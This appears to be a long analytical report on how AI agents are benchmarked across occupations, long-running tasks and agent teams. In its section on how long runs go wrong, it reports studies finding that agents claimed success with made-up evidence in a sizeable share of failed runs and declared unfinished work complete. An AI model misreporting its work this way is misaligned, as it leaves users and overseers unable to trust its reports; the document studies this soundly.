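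It is much less clear how reliably such agents do their customers' errands. OpenAI's launch page gives benchmark scores and demonstrations, but no success rate for real use. The nearest public evidence is AgentIF-OneDay, a set of 104 everyday tasks from work, study and private life with 767 yes-or-no scoring points. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 0.63 for ChatGPT's agent, 0.65 for Manus and 0.80 for AutoClaw, out of 1. These scores include partial credit and come from a language-model judge, and the ChatGPT result predates GPT-6 Astra.

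Zheng and colleagues also built a harness that divides each request into smaller jobs and checks the finished work against the original request. It raised the score of the model GLM-5.2 from 0.77 to 0.82 but nearly doubled the average time to 54 minutes. With the harness, only 58 of the 104 tasks received full marks, and a user would have to check every result to find the other 46.

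## Testing work from many occupations

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a time horizon of about six and a half hours on METR's software tasks. On GDPval, a test of office work from 44 occupations, professionals rated its work at least as good as an expert's in 71% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects that clients had already paid for, it reached that standard in 2.5% of projects. The model ran at a higher reasoning setting on GDPval, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Whether gains in software carry over to other work depends a good deal on the kind of work tested.

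### A single deliverable or a whole project

One way to test AI on work from many occupations is to have professionals write assignments that each end in a document or spreadsheet, with all the necessary material attached. Almost any desk job can supply such assignments. The other way is to collect projects that people have already sold. These retain awkward parts of real work, such as a dozen files that must be consistent with one another, but they exist only in trades that sell work by the project.

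GDPval takes the first approach. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations that people do largely on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and a task takes a professional seven hours on average. In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and must prepare a quote in Excel from a price list, following World Health Organization standards that it has to look up. A professional then compares the agent's file with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

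When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47% of comparisons with experts' work and GPT-5 38.8%, CoinGeek reported. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). If a tie counts as half a win, that is 67%, and since 50% would mean no overall preference, the graders preferred the model's work to the experts'. But the score doesn't show how bad the model's work was in the 26% of comparisons it lost, and a quote with the wrong price does more harm than one with a clumsy layout. Brand and Burnham also point out that little is known about how the graders avoid judging by appearances, and that about 5% of the tasks concern then-future events that have since happened, so an agent can look up the outcomes.

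The 74% figure is also getting old. OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch material for GPT-6 Astra in September, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The testing company Artificial Analysis still runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which a language model compares the work of two AI models and no human work is involved. The resulting Elo ratings, like those for chess players, rank the models relative to each other but can't show whether any of them matches a professional. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that GPT-6 Astra was much more efficient, needing 24 turns per task compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

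### Projects that clients had paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team cut 550 past projects to 240, worth $143,991 in total. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The team excluded work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also needed results that people could judge by eye or ear, so the projects lean heavily toward multimedia.

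Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly every project fails and evaluators who rejected everything without looking would agree even more often.

The best results have risen quickly from a very low base. The number of projects in the table is calculated from the rate.

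| Agent | Projects automated | Of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | about 38 |

The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could easily be luck. Fable 5's lead is less likely to be. Accounting for sampling error alone, its rate is between about 12% and 21%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have fallen to 14.6%.

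Some of the rise probably comes from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project, a $30 budget and little of the relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents in the July setup had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a graphics processor where needed, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends them back for revision until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. Claude Opus 4.5 already had longer time limits and more software but scored under 4%, so those changes can't explain much of the rise on their own. The second agent's effect is harder to separate from that of the newer models.

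In these examples, the agents' work was still far from a finished product. One client wanted a model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's deliverables and says a client would have accepted none of them.

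The automatic judge, an agent the researchers built to replace the human evaluators, also failed to detect the fake bathroom. To do so, it would have had to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, which is the kind of work that agents do badly. The researchers had calibrated the judge on older models, whose true success rate was 3.3%. On the new models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human figures in both cases, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

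### Time horizons outside software

In 2025, METR tried to extend its time horizon measurements beyond its own tasks, using nine benchmarks from different domains. The median doubling time was about four months, which multiplies a horizon by 8 in a year. The doubling times ranged from 2.5 months, or 28 times in a year, to 17 months, or 1.6 times. METR found similar exponential trends across domains, but the horizons differed greatly. A horizon can double quickly and still be very short, so rapid progress in an occupation doesn't imply that agents are useful there yet.

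The Remote Labor Index has since cast doubt on using time horizons for mixed work. Its freelancers reported how long each project took, and by July the models were passing enough projects for the Center for AI Safety to try fitting time horizons. It gave up because the success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

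Each model succeeded only 15 to 38 times, too few to rule out a modest decline. The freelancers also reported their own hours, though these correlate well with what clients paid. The result still fits with other tests. Longer jobs are usually harder within one kind of work, such as repairing software or filling in forms on a screen, but across very different kinds, difficulty depends more on the kind of work than on the hours. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but a single horizon for "remote work" would still average over jobs that are trivial for agents and jobs they can't do at all.

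### Broad coverage with automatic grading

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers 55 fields of non-physical work, taken from the US government's classification of occupations. More than 250 industry experts helped build over 1,000 tasks. Programs grade the results against hidden answers, which avoids the cost of human evaluators and the risk that the automatic judge can be fooled. In one task the agent lays out a circuit board, and in another it downloads data on lung cancer patients and calculates survival curves for those with a particular mutation.

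In June, GPT-5.5 in Codex fully completed 24.0% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 completed 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. On the hardest of three tiers, most agents completed none. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has results from late November on a revised set of 122 public tasks:

| Model | Fully completed | Score with partial credit |
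|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |

The top four are within four tasks of each other, so their order means little. The rise since June is too large to be noise, but its exact size is uncertain because the tasks changed.

Companies quote other numbers for the same exam. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3%, which matches neither column, and doesn't say how it calculated the score. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it reports only the model's leads over others. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at a twentieth of the cost and GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost. The Fable 5.2 result excludes nine tasks on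 which another model had to take over.

Automatic grading also restricts what the exam can contain. Only two of the 122 tasks are legal work, and one of those is calculating fees from a billing register under a set of rules, which is real legal work but closer to bookkeeping than to advising a client. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to covering occupations evenly. They think most AI revenue will come from a few fields where very capable models repay their cost, so their test covers 11 of those, including chip design, finance and biology, and skips government and real estate. The best model scored 12% on it in early November. GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month, but in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) called it bad at software engineering. A model can evidently lead across mixed professional work without being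 especially good at the work METR measures.

### Law, finance and medicine

Scores within a single profession vary almost as much as scores between professions. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which take an expert about two hours each. In one task, the agent must decide whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The files it needs are mixed with material about other clients and half-finished projects. The best model passed 30% in February. By September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points, on the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor revised the tasks in between, which may explain part of the increase, but irrelevant files alone no longer seem to stop the best agents.

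Scores on other legal tests are much lower. Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5.1 on two of them, and it scored 55.3% on Legal Research Bench and 6.7% on a benchmark of legal assignments from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. Refusals don't explain the gap, since counting them as failures changes each score by less than a point. Anthropic reported 13.3% on Harvey's benchmark for the older Claude Fable 5, about twice the score Vals AI reported for Fable 5.1. A difference in test setups is a more likely explanation than a decline in the newer model's legal ability.

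In finance, the harness can matter as much as the AI model. MBABench 2.0 has 101 tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra at 15.8% (16 tasks) in Codex and 7.9% (8 tasks) in ChatGPT.

A single upgrade gives a cleaner view of whether gains carry over, because the developer and most of the testing methods stay the same. These are OpenAI's own results for two models it released a few months apart:

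| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
| AutomationBench (office tasks across several programs) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% | 5.7 |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 60.5% | 63.4% | 2.9 |
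| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

Scores on office automation rose about as much as scores on command-line work, while scores in medicine and the life sciences barely rose. So gains in software carry over mostly to similar work, which takes many steps on a computer and produces a result that a program can check. These comparisons are rough because a percentage point doesn't represent the same amount of progress on every test, and some of the tests may have less room left for improvement than their scores suggest.

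### When more effort does not help

The critic in the Remote Labor Index helped agents use a bigger budget to produce better work. An agent can open a rendering, see that it is wrong and try again, but it gets no such feedback when it predicts the outcome of a laboratory experiment.

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested this with 100 tasks from recently published experiments and 16 from unpublished ones. The agent receives the materials and the procedure, and ranks the variants by the result it expects, such as the yield of a reaction. It has eight hours, a graphics processor and access to the web, though it may not look up the answer. The score is the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the measured one. For *n* variants, where *d* is how many places a variant is from its true position, that is

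$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. In one task, GPT-6 Astra spent 6.6 hours ranking 13 versions of a copper-catalyzed reaction and scored 0.75, which means a typical version was between two and three places from its correct position. Random guessing would put it about five places off. The best average score on the published experiments was only 0.478, equivalent to an error of nearly four places in a list of 13.

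Raising GPT-6 Astra from medium to maximum effort multiplied its running time by 4.8 and did not improve its score. The 95% interval rules out a gain of more than 0.031. Across all thirteen combinations of model and settings, Tu and colleagues found no detectable link between the score and running time, tool calls, web pages fetched or graphics processor use. Thirteen is a small sample for detecting correlations, so the comparison within GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence.

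The agents mostly used the tools competently but ranked by the wrong criteria. They computed a chemical property that was easy to calculate but did not determine the outcome, or they abandoned a good early draft because of an unchecked assumption. Their rankings correlated at 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements, so averaging several models' answers would probably not help much.

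The selection of tasks makes the agents look somewhat worse than they are. The agents tend to assume that results rise or fall steadily with some property, and the researchers avoided experiments where extending a simple trend gives the right order. The researchers also chose most of the published tasks partly for difficulty, judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. Neither choice explains why more effort made no difference. On the unpublished experiments, which the researchers picked without looking at any model's scores, the predictions of twelve of the thirteen agents were still significantly better than chance.

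### One model on four tests

Claude Fable 5 has results on most of these tests, so comparing its scores shows how much test design affects them. The Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA figures are Anthropic's, as reproduced by CodingFleet.

| Test | Result | What the agent must produce | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | working code, or a computer in the right state | automatic tests |
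| GDPval-AA | Elo of 1932 | documents, spreadsheets and slides | a language model comparing two AI models' work |
| Agents' Last Exam (June) | 22.0% | files from specialist software | a program with a hidden answer |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | video, audio, 3D models and drawings | people acting as the client |

The Elo rating was 42 points above the next model's in Anthropic's table. On the usual scale, that lead means winning about 56% of comparisons between the two models, but it doesn't measure how either would do against a person.

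File types probably account for most of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The original GDPval used nearly the same grading rule as the Remote Labor Index (at least as good as a professional's work), and both supply everything the agent needs. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take longer, but length made no difference to success within that benchmark. The main remaining difference is the type of output. An agent can check a report by rereading its text, but to check an animation it has to watch it in the right program and notice if the voice and picture are out of sync.

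Grading rules can change a score by just as much. GPT-6 Astra scores 42.6% or 73.1% on the same run of Agents' Last Exam, depending on whether partial work counts. Refusals also distort the comparison. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI. Fable 5's score therefore partly reflects the older model's ability when tasks are handed over, and Anthropic's safety rules when refusals count as failures.

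All four tests specify the work in advance, so the brief matters less in this comparison than it would in a real job. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work with 50 sets of messy records, includes problems that the client never mentions. In one case, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly replied that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but it didn't warn her that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. A grader who compared that answer with a human expert's might catch the omission, but only if the expert had mentioned the deadline.

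## Testing runs that last for days or simulated months

An agent can answer Anna's question about the condo in one sitting. A job that lasts for days gives it far more chances to make mistakes, and each mistake can affect more of the work that follows. The damage depends on how many of its own mistakes the agent notices and fixes, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

### How errors add up

Suppose a job has *n* steps, each step depends on the one before, and the agent gets each step right with probability *p*. If it never repairs an error, the whole job succeeds with probability

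$$P = p^n$$

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 239 steps 9% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 239 steps 79% of the time.

Agents do repair errors, though. If an agent catches and fixes a share *r* of them before they do any harm, the formula becomes

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\right)^n$$

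If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, fixing four in five of its errors raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 82%. It can then do jobs five times as long at the same success rate. Success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, reaching 14% at 1,000. A thorough test at the end of the job helps more, because the agent can keep fixing things until everything passes. This is probably one reason agents could write a C compiler even though their measured time horizons were around twelve hours.

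In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by seven models released in 2025. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. If every error had been fatal, only about 10% of all runs would have succeeded, instead of 34%. Estimating a run's chance of success by multiplying the success rates of its steps can therefore give a figure that is much too low.

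### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's data in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord's model replaces steps with minutes of human working time and assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute. Success then decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% time horizon *T*₅₀ is the half-life. For a task of length *t*, the success rate *S* and the horizon *T*<sub>q</sub> for any other success rate *q* are

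$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_q = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time will complete a two-day task a quarter of the time.

The model has only one adjustable number, compared with two in METR's curve, so the measured ratios are a fair test of it:

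| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 (old suite) | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |

All three ratios are below 0.32. The last one is probably too low, because a few failures on very easy tasks distort METR's curve for that model. But the ratio was still only 0.17 to 0.23 in the March note, where METR tried other curves and corrected for noise in the task lengths.

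Nguyen and Fithian found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were on average hardly more difficult than shorter ones. This is also hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate, under which an agent that completes half of 30-minute tasks should complete 95% of two-minute tasks.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times. It adds a number *k* that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

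$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls over time, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the rest. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, takes 0.6 as typical of agents. At that value the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, and success rates look like this:

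| Task length | Half-life model (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

People with the same 50% horizon as agents would do worse than them on short tasks and better on long ones. Newer models fail less often at every task length, but their *k* has shown no clear trend toward the human value.

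The data compare short tasks with long ones and don't record when a run went wrong, so they don't show that agents get steadier as they work. A mixture of easy and impossible tasks would produce the same curve even if agents never recovered from mistakes, and GPT-5's often all-or-nothing results, described earlier, suggest that METR's tasks are such a mixture. The human figure has a similar problem, since a group of people with different abilities would produce a low *k* even if each person had a constant failure rate.

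The data also don't show which curve is right. Of 14 models, seven are fit better by the Weibull curve and seven by METR's. The two curves nearly coincide around 50% success but differ greatly at high reliability. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

### Hundreds of steps in 90 minutes

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, each limited to 90 minutes. Many of the tasks are projects that the researchers deliberately broke, such as a program that detects floods in satellite images. The agent sees a few simple tests, but most of the credit depends on hidden ones with harder inputs, such as rotated images or missing values. An average run took 239 steps, 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes, and cost about $11.

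Each task has several graded parts. With a weight *w* for each part and a score *r* between 0 and 1, the total is

$$R = \frac{\sum w_k r_k}{\sum w_k}$$

An agent passes a task if *R* is at least 0.95. Grok 4.5 did best, passing 13 tasks (28.3%), nine of them with a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 passed seven each. The average pass rate was 6.4%, and ten of the models never got a perfect score. Another 90 runs, nearly twice as many as passed, scored between 0.75 and 0.95, earning partial credit that a simple pass rate leaves out.

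In the simple model without repair, a 6.4% pass rate over 239 steps would mean that agents got 98.9% of steps right. But most runs did not end with one fatal error. In 79% of the unsuccessful runs that Li and colleagues classified, the agent was still working when time ran out. These runs were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. In another 19%, the agent stopped too soon. Fourteen of those runs had already scored at least 0.75, and on one legal task, seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left.

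A time limit also penalizes slow models, so these scores partly measure speed. They don't include GPT-6 Astra. Its result mentioned earlier, 36 of 77 tasks solved in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, comes from a different set of tasks with a three-hour limit.

### Simulated businesses

A simulated business can test whether an agent copes with the consequences of decisions it made months earlier, without taking months to run. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine business. The individual decisions are simple, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. Wang and colleagues note that every model in the original evaluation had runs that went off course because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop.

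In Vending-Bench, another language model plays the suppliers. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) object in *CEO-BENCH* that this setup can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. In their own simulation, formulas determine almost everything. The agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It can use 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. Its score is the cash left at the end, and the run ends early if its cash falls below zero.

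The agent can't see what customers are willing to pay or how satisfied they are, so it has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network. Research takes days or weeks to produce benefits, and the effects of a bad decision may not appear until customers start to leave. Meanwhile, competitors keep raising the quality customers expect.

Each model had three runs. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million in any run, and many of the others went bankrupt. None of the models matched a program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. The comparison favors the program, because whoever wrote its rules presumably knew how the simulator worked, while the agents had to discover it.

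Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run and kept a small customer base throughout. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and attracted more customers, but became passive after building up some cash and at one point had no customers left. The agent makes decisions weekly, so 500 days is only about 71 rounds. A weak result is therefore evidence of poor planning under uncertainty, not of an inability to keep working for a long time.

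### How long runs go wrong

Agents mostly run out of time when given 90 minutes, but often leave much of it unused when given many hours. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of these runs, the agent stopped on its own, typically after about a third of the time allowed. They also studied 1,517 runs on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, and 77% of those ended early.

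Agents tend to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it improves on their earlier submissions. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop set a new best score only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for earlier submissions in the same runs. In the logs, agents usually end by claiming that the work is complete (87% of stops) and rarely mention time (3%). But other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment and kept going gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

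Stopping early also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 ranked last of seven models on AutoLab when measured by improvement over the full time allowed, but second when measured by improvement per hour of actual work.

Failed runs usually go wrong long before the output shows it. Of the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, half had made the decisive error by step 7, and half could no longer be recovered by about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16, and the typical failed run lasted 27 steps. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. It discovered the mistake at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project's history.

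In 58% of the failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error. Unchecked assumptions, like the one about the folder, caused 31% of failures, and requirements that the agent ignored or forgot caused another 15%. To find a forgotten requirement in a log, a reviewer has to compare the later work with the original instructions, because the agent's own account often looks sensible.

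Zhao and colleagues also recorded what agents mostly did once a run was past saving:

| Behavior in the log | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Runs checks that can't change the result | 28% | 15% |
| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% |

Agents made up evidence in 26% of failed runs, usually after the run could no longer succeed, so a claim of success after a long struggle deserves particular suspicion. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for unsuccessful ones. Agents reacted to error messages in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

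Wang and colleagues found much the same in 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. The original fault typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude did the labeling, and many of the runs were short, so this is supporting evidence at best. Both studies may also make errors look earlier than they are, because they measure timing as a share of the run's length, and a failed run can continue long after its decisive error.

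In very long sessions, an agent can also keep using tokens without doing any work. *Stateless Language Agents* describes a run on a graphics-processor task that made its last improvement after 231 million tokens and continued to a billion. In 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, the agents called no tools. They had declared their solutions optimal, and each restart returned them to the conversation in which they had decided to stop.

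The paper also cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which agents worked in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents at first improved faster than they would have by making independent attempts, but they fell behind as the sessions grew longer. Several shorter sessions could therefore beat one long session on the same budget.

### Summaries, restarts and checkpoints

Compaction keeps a long session within the context window, but it doesn't make an agent reconsider its approach. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one optimization problem. The best score from each run ranged from 68 to 100. In each run, the agent mostly kept refining the kind of solution it had settled on early, even though the harness periodically compacted the conversation.

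One remedy is to delete the conversation and keep the files. A third and two-thirds of the way through the budget, the harness makes four copies of the files and starts a new conversation with each. The copies work separately for a while, and the harness continues with the best one. Over 13 tasks, with runs of up to 107 hours, this method scored 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same budget, a single long run scored 0.47 and the best of four shorter runs scored 0.54.

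The method uses about 54% of its budget on copies that it throws away, counting a similar round at the start. It also needs a program that can score unfinished work. A single long run did better on one of the 13 tasks, which involved breaking a cipher.

Zheng and colleagues tested a more drastic kind of restart, in which the new run starts from scratch, by calculating what various rules would have scored on runs they had already recorded. The table shows their results for AutoLab and then FrontierSWE, alongside Cai and colleagues' separate tests of forking and fresh conversations on 11 tasks.

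| Method | Measured effect | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start again from nothing when the agent quits | +4.4 and +3.5 points out of 100 | 20% to 26% of the time limit in extra work |
| Also start again after a long spell without improvement | −4.6 and −11.5 points compared with the row above | Abandons work in progress |
| New conversation, same files | From 0.45 to 0.55 | Loses reasoning that isn't in the files |
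| Four copies, same conversation | From 0.45 to 0.57 | Discards three of the four copies each time |
| Four copies, new conversations | From 0.45 to 0.71 | Both of the costs above |

Restarting the agent when it quits helps because it uses time that would otherwise be wasted, provided the harness keeps the best submission from any attempt. If the harness returned the last attempt's final result instead, restarting would lose about 8 points. Restarting helps most with models that stop very early, adding 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 on AutoLab.

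Restarting a stalled run is a mistake more often than one might expect. After a long spell without improvement, the next improvement is less likely to come soon, but it is no smaller when it does. Its size depends mostly on how far the run is behind other runs on the same task. Zheng and colleagues used this to build a rule that stops a run when it has little left to gain. At half the usual time, the rule scored 5 to 6 points more than the best simple alternatives, but it needs other models' scores on the same task, which aren't available for a new job.

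The two studies seem to disagree about restarts because they restart different things. Cai and colleagues' agents lose their conversation but keep their files, whereas Zheng and colleagues' agents lose both. The evidence favors restarting a stalled job with a new conversation and the existing files. However, all the tasks were scored automatically, and Zheng and colleagues' results come from recorded runs and still need testing on live ones.

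A harness can also start every session afresh and build the prompt from a record of what the agents tried and how each attempt scored. *Stateless Language Agents* did this on a task of speeding up a program, and matched the final result of the strongest rival method with 93% fewer tokens in Codex and 84% fewer in Claude Code. The agent that read the summaries and planned the work used less than 0.6% of the tokens. Some of the gain came from dividing the work among several agents.

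Short tests would have missed much of the benefit. On four FrontierSWE tasks, the method trailed the best rival after 175 million tokens and led after 700 million. When the researchers let the agents see each other's work again on the program task, the final program was 5 to 11 processor cycles slower after another 100 million tokens, but 224 cycles slower over a full run of a billion tokens. Only the Codex result on the program task comes from repeated full runs, because one long run can cost thousands of dollars.

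Checkpoints, which are saved copies of an agent's state, protect against only some failures. Wang and colleagues judged that going back to just before the original fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo anything the agent has done outside its own computer, and the restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

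The harness also has to detect when to go back. Zhao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether runs in progress were already unrecoverable. Its warnings were correct 82% of the time, but it caught fewer than 9% of failures while there was still a chance to fix them. Giving it the task's requirements as well as the task's name raised the share of unrecoverable runs it recognized from 18% to 29%.

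## Testing teams of agents that work in parallel

The forked copies in Cai and colleagues' experiment worked in parallel but never communicated. Agents in a team can divide up a job or share what they find. This should make a team faster or better than separate copies, but coordination uses tokens and causes new mistakes. Strong results from large teams are also hard to interpret, because a hundred agents use far more computing power than one.

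### Three ways to arrange a team

In the simplest arrangement, several agents attempt the same task independently, and the harness scores their results and keeps the best one. This only works if there is a way to score the results. The agents also don't benefit from each other's discoveries.

In the second arrangement, a lead agent splits the job, assigns the parts to helpers and combines their work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites Claude Code, which can delegate parts of a task to subagents, and notes that developers often hard-code the roles. Each helper has its own context window, so the team can take in more material than a single agent. But the lead usually sees only the helpers' reports, which may leave out something important.

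In the third arrangement, the agents are peers with no lead. They share a store of work, such as a forum, a code repository or a database, and each decides what to do next. No agent has to wait for instructions, but two agents may do the same job or overwrite each other's files.

### The limit on speed

Some steps can't start until others finish, and this limits how much time a team can save. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply a formula from computer engineering called Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel on *n* agents, the job gets faster by a factor of at most

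$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{n}}$$

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, two of which must be done in sequence. Then *p*, the share of the work that can be done in parallel, is 0.8. Four agents can make the job 2.5 times faster, ten can make it 3.6 times faster, and 1,000 can make it only 4.98 times faster. With 1,000 agents, the parallel work takes 29 seconds, but the sequential work still takes two hours.

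The formula ignores the time agents spend coordinating. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured the effect of this coordination by giving teams of one to five agents small programming jobs, each with 20 parts. In some jobs 18 of the parts were independent, and in others 16 depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own parts, the median run was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed.

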